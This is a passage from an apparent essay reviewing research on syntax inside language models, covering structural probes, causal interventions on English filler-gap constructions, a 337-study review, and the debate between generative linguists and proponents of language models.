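Systematic vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour either. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on a word such as *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop shared parts only for the pairings in their training data. The tests with new pairings don't rule this out, because those pairings were new only to the formula. McCoy and colleagues draw a comparison with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. In its vectors, *king* minus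 *man* plus *woman* comes out close to *queen*, but if *queen* had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. A grammar that lists *hedgehog* as a noun and allows any noun phrase as subject or object can put it in either position without extra examples.

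## English grammar inside language models

Linguists disagree about the grammar of English, so anyone who looks for it inside a language model has to start from a theory that may be wrong. Dunbar (2019), in *Generative grammar, neural networks, and the implementational mapping problem*, asked what a network might contain once we have chosen a theory. It might contain a grammar that the theory allows, a notational variant of one, or an approximation to one. Or it might have reached an unforeseen solution, inside or outside the theory.

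Dunbar was replying to Pater, who wanted linguists and network researchers to collaborate more closely. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, describe what speakers compute and how they represent it, which are Marr's first two levels. They usually leave open how a brain carries this out. Connecting such a theory to a physical system requires specifying which states of the system correspond to which parts of the theory, then judging how well they match. Dunbar called this the implementational mapping problem. It arises for trained networks as well as brains, since nobody designs how a trained network works. In 2019 researchers could often show that a network had learned a construction, but they had few ways to find out what it had learned.

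### Ruling out shortcuts

The usual behavioural test compares two sentences that differ in one word. After *The ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive*, a model should prefer *is* to *are*, because the verb agrees with *ratio*. Linzen's *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, another reply to Pater, explains how a model can pass many such tests without any syntax. In 95 per cent of cases in Wikipedia, no noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and its verb, so a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun is usually right. Similarly, a model that looks only at the previous word prefers *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* to *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* because *who is* is more common than *who crying*.

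Researchers can exclude such shortcuts by controlling what a model sees in training. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where every verb was next to its subject. The verbs in that text could have been agreeing with either their subjects or the nearest noun. After *The key to the cabinets*, the models preferred *is* to *are*, so they had apparently learned agreement with the subject. This is good evidence that they learned some syntax, but it doesn't favour any one theory, because every serious grammar of English makes verbs agree with their subjects.

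### What 337 studies found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with more than 3,000 separate results. The most consistent results are about behaviour. On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, models scored 72 per cent on average, where guessing would score 50. The median was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement, but below 75 per cent for quantifiers and for words such as *ever* that need a suitable, often negative, context. Models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on the others.

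These medians probably understate what current models can do, because 30 per cent of the results in the review come from BERT, a model from 2018, and 58 per cent come from BERT and its variants combined. The best model on BLiMP already matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. The results may not hold for other languages, because 69 per cent of the articles tested only English. In studies that covered 113 languages, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how much digital material a language has.

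The evidence about internal workings is also mostly positive, but it is harder to interpret. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent recovered syntactic information from the models' vectors, most often from the middle layers. Of 140 studies that examined internal mechanisms, some of which also used probes, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Both figures rely on the researchers' own verdicts, and researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The studies of mechanisms used more than 80 methods. When Graichen and colleagues sorted these studies by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine.

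Only 19 per cent of the research used interventions, so most of it can't show that models use the syntactic information they contain.

### Probes for syntax trees

Probing for syntax became popular after John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced their structural probe in 2019. The probe tests for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In *the cat that the dogs chased sleeps*, *cat* is five words from *sleeps* but only one link away, while *dogs* is two words from *sleeps* but three links away, through *chased* and *cat*. The probe is a linear map trained to make the squared distance between two words' vectors approximate the number of links between the words. Hewitt and Manning found that one map could recover much of the tree for new sentences.

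One objection to probing is that the probe may itself learn to parse. It is trained on sentences that someone has already parsed, and the model's vectors identify the words. The probe could therefore learn, for example, that *the* usually depends on a nearby noun, even if the model had not. Probing an untrained network for comparison, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, helps show how much the probe learned by itself.

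That comparison still doesn't show that the model uses the tree, and the review gives an indirect reason to doubt that it does. Models handle some phenomena much better than others, but probing studies succeed about equally often for all of them. If probes measured the knowledge that models rely on, we would expect them to fail more often on the phenomena that models handle poorly. Graichen and colleagues note that probing studies of models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

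### Seven constructions with a gap

In *I know who the man liked*, nothing follows *liked* because *who* is its object. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place after *liked* the gap. Relative clauses and several other constructions also have fillers and gaps, and many theories hold that all these constructions share an underlying structure.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat them alike. They used three sizes of Pythia model and seven constructions, each with a matching version that has no gap. In these examples, the bold part is what the model should predict next:

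| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after *know* | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after *wonder* | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
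| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

Suppose the base is *I know that the man liked* and the source is *I know who the man liked*. At each layer, and at each word from the filler onwards, the researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that controls whether the model predicts a gap. They swapped only the coordinate along that direction, and adjusted the direction until the swap made the model predict a full stop instead of *him*.

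The researchers then applied directions trained on some constructions to others, for instance by training on six constructions and testing on the seventh. They also tried the directions on two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which links distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object, such as *liked*, with verbs that don't, such as *ran*. Here the model again predicts either *him* or a full stop, so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would affect this task too.

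In one-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the constructions left out of training than on either control, at every word tested. Transfer was particularly strong into pseudo-clefts, where the next word is *was* rather than a full stop. The directions therefore seem to represent something like "this verb's object has already appeared", which applies to several constructions.

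### One rule or several?

Boguraev and colleagues found large differences in how well directions transferred between the seven constructions, whereas a single rule that depended only on the filler and the gap should transfer about equally well between all of them. Directions taken from common constructions tended to work in other constructions, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions taken from others. They suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that the model reuses these mechanisms for rare ones.

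Two constructions didn't fit this pattern. Relative clauses were the most common construction, but their directions transferred poorly to the others. Topicalization was rare, but directions from other constructions had little effect on it. The researchers explain both exceptions by grammatical similarity, since transfer was stronger between constructions that shared features such as the type of filler or the inverted word order of *did the man like*. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are very few for establishing a trend.

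Transfer was also weaker between sentences with *who* and sentences with *what*, even within one construction, although the usual rules for gaps are the same whether the filler is a person or a thing. This is only weak evidence against a shared rule. In priming experiments, people reuse a structure more readily when the two sentences also share words, but researchers don't conclude from this that people have a separate structure for each word. The search for a direction may also pick up some of the specific difference between *who* and *that*, along with the general difference between having a filler and not having one.

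The results for longer sentences are harder to reconcile with a grammar, which would normally handle an extra clause by applying the same rules again. In *I know who the woman said that the man liked*, the gap belongs to the second clause. Directions trained on one-clause sentences worked on *who the woman*, lost their effect around *said that the*, and recovered by *liked*. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the words before *said* don't show whether there will be a second clause. But directions trained on two-clause sentences transferred between constructions, so the model must carry the information across the clause boundary, apparently in a different form.

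The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt object that the method depends on how similar these constructions look. All seven remove a direct object, and the researchers chose sentences that line up word by word. The generative argument for a shared structure relies on constructions that look much less alike but obey the same restrictions. For example, *What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?* is ungrammatical because its gap is inside the noun phrase *the claim that humans need*, which linguists call an island. The same restriction applies to clefts, topicalizations and even comparisons, so *Engineers need less syntactic bias than I believe the claim that humans do* is also ungrammatical.

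Lidz and Howitt also cite a 2024 experiment in which training on clefts taught models to respect islands in clefts but made them stop doing so in sentences like *Syntax is easy to ignore*. This suggests separate rules for the two constructions, or at least rules that interfere with each other. However, the models were recurrent networks, so the result may not apply to the transformers that Boguraev and colleagues tested.

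The controls show that the directions have little effect on other tasks, but not that the search would fail for a false rule. It might succeed, since parasite features have already made gender seem to control agreement. One could check this by searching for a direction that fits a false rule, such as that plural fillers leave gaps and singular ones don't.

### What follows for linguistics?

Futrell and Mahowald think language models should change linguistics without replacing it. They describe grammatical structure as a "real pattern", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We use people's beliefs and desires to predict what they do, even though there may be nothing in the brain that corresponds neatly to each belief. Similarly, a category such as "subject" can be real because it makes verbs easy to predict, even if the mechanism in a brain or network is messy.

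Quine would say that such a grammar fits the model but may not guide it. The linguists Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski object that this view makes "linguistic structure is real" a truism. The philosopher Raphaël Millière is more sympathetic but argues for the stronger claim that models implement particular algorithms. He thinks researchers can use causal abstraction to test which ones, provided they restrict the maps and require correct predictions for new cases.

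Futrell and Mahowald use c-command, a relation between parts of a syntactic tree, to illustrate what an ideal discovery might look like. In *The manager that the architects like doubted himself*, the phrase headed by *manager* c-commands *himself*. The phrase *the architects* doesn't, because it is inside the relative clause, so *themselves* would be wrong. They imagine a unit in a language model that is positive for a pair of words exactly when the first c-commands the second. They don't expect to find anything so tidy, but they say that finding it would show that c-command is useful for processing English and that a model can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. To show that the model uses c-command, someone would still have to change the unit's value and see whether the model then accepted *themselves*.

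Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic models of strings, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman" in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their response to the commentaries. They reply that learning language from sound doesn't limit children to representing sound, and that a grammar can assign probabilities while building trees. They are right, since Allen-Zhu and Li's networks formed categories from strings of letters alone.

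The success of language models also doesn't rule out that they contain a generative grammar. McCoy, who also worked on the symbol-structure experiments, argues that networks can embody generative theories. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages, which they had chosen to fit a generative theory of syllables. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. Because the training languages were chosen this way, the result shows that networks and generative theories are compatible, but not that ordinary training leads to such a theory. Futrell and Mahowald say that if a learner with few built-in biases did arrive at the formal machinery of generative linguistics, it would be "a striking victory for generativism". For now, they think the success of language models favours the rival tradition,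 in which grammar emerges from patterns of use.

### Competence and innards

The generative reply relies on the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it. Networks learn from performance, and *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (Bever, Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that imitating performance well doesn't explain the knowledge behind it. Its evidence includes mistakes that ChatGPT made in 2023, such as missing the ambiguity of *The chicken is ready to eat*. Such evidence dates quickly; when Futrell and Mahowald retried a puzzle that other critics had used against earlier models, newer models solved it.

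Bever and colleagues' more lasting point is that nobody knew how individual trained networks work. They say a network is useful to psychologists only if we have a theory of its "innards", which might or might not match the theory of human innards. This is close to Dunbar's mapping problem, and Futrell and Mahowald also want research on it. The two groups disagree mainly about whether that research is likely to teach us anything about people.

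Both sides cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned real rules of a foreign language and invented rules based on the position of words in the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald note that people learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones, so the ability to learn "impossible" languages doesn't make a model unlike people. Bever and colleagues note that the real rules activated Broca's area, which is important for language, while the invented ones activated only areas for general problem-solving. Together, these observations show that people can perform about equally well on two kinds of rule while using different parts of the brain. Researchers could test whether this is also true of a language model by training it on both kinds of rule and checking whether disabling the parts it uses for one also impairs the other.

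### Evidence that could favour one grammar

Most of the findings so far fit several theories of syntax. Elliot Murphy and colleagues object that probes like Hewitt and Manning's find links between words, whereas syntax is about phrases. Anyone who knows the main word of each phrase can work out the links from a phrase structure, so finding the links neither rules out phrases nor supports them. The edits to GPT-OSS, which moved words to new places in a sentence's structure, don't settle this either, because theories with and without phrases can agree about which noun an adjective modifies.

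An experiment can separate the theories only by testing something they disagree about. A dependency tree for *dogs chase cats* links both nouns directly to the verb, while many phrase-structure grammars group *chase cats* into a verb phrase without *dogs*. In *dogs chase cats and wolves do too*, *do* stands for that verb phrase. If a model stored the phrase as a unit and used it to interpret *do*, replacing the unit with one for *eat fish* should change the model's interpretation of the second clause to wolves eating fish, while leaving *dogs* as the subject of the first. This result would favour grammars with verb phrases, especially if the same search found no unit for *dogs chase*.

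Other disagreements may not be testable in this way. Some theories put a silent element called a trace in the gap, while others mark the verb as missing its object. The transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found fits both. If the two kinds of theory predict the same result for every change to a network's vectors, they are notational variants as descriptions of the network.

Islands offer a better test of whether there is one rule for gaps or several. The test requires a model that reliably rejects gaps inside islands in many constructions. Researchers could look for whatever makes the model reject a gap inside *the claim that humans need* in questions, and disable it. The model should then start to accept such gaps in clefts and comparisons as well if one restriction covers the whole language, but only in questions if each construction has its own. Similar wording would be a poor explanation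 for an effect shared by questions and comparisons, because the two look so different.
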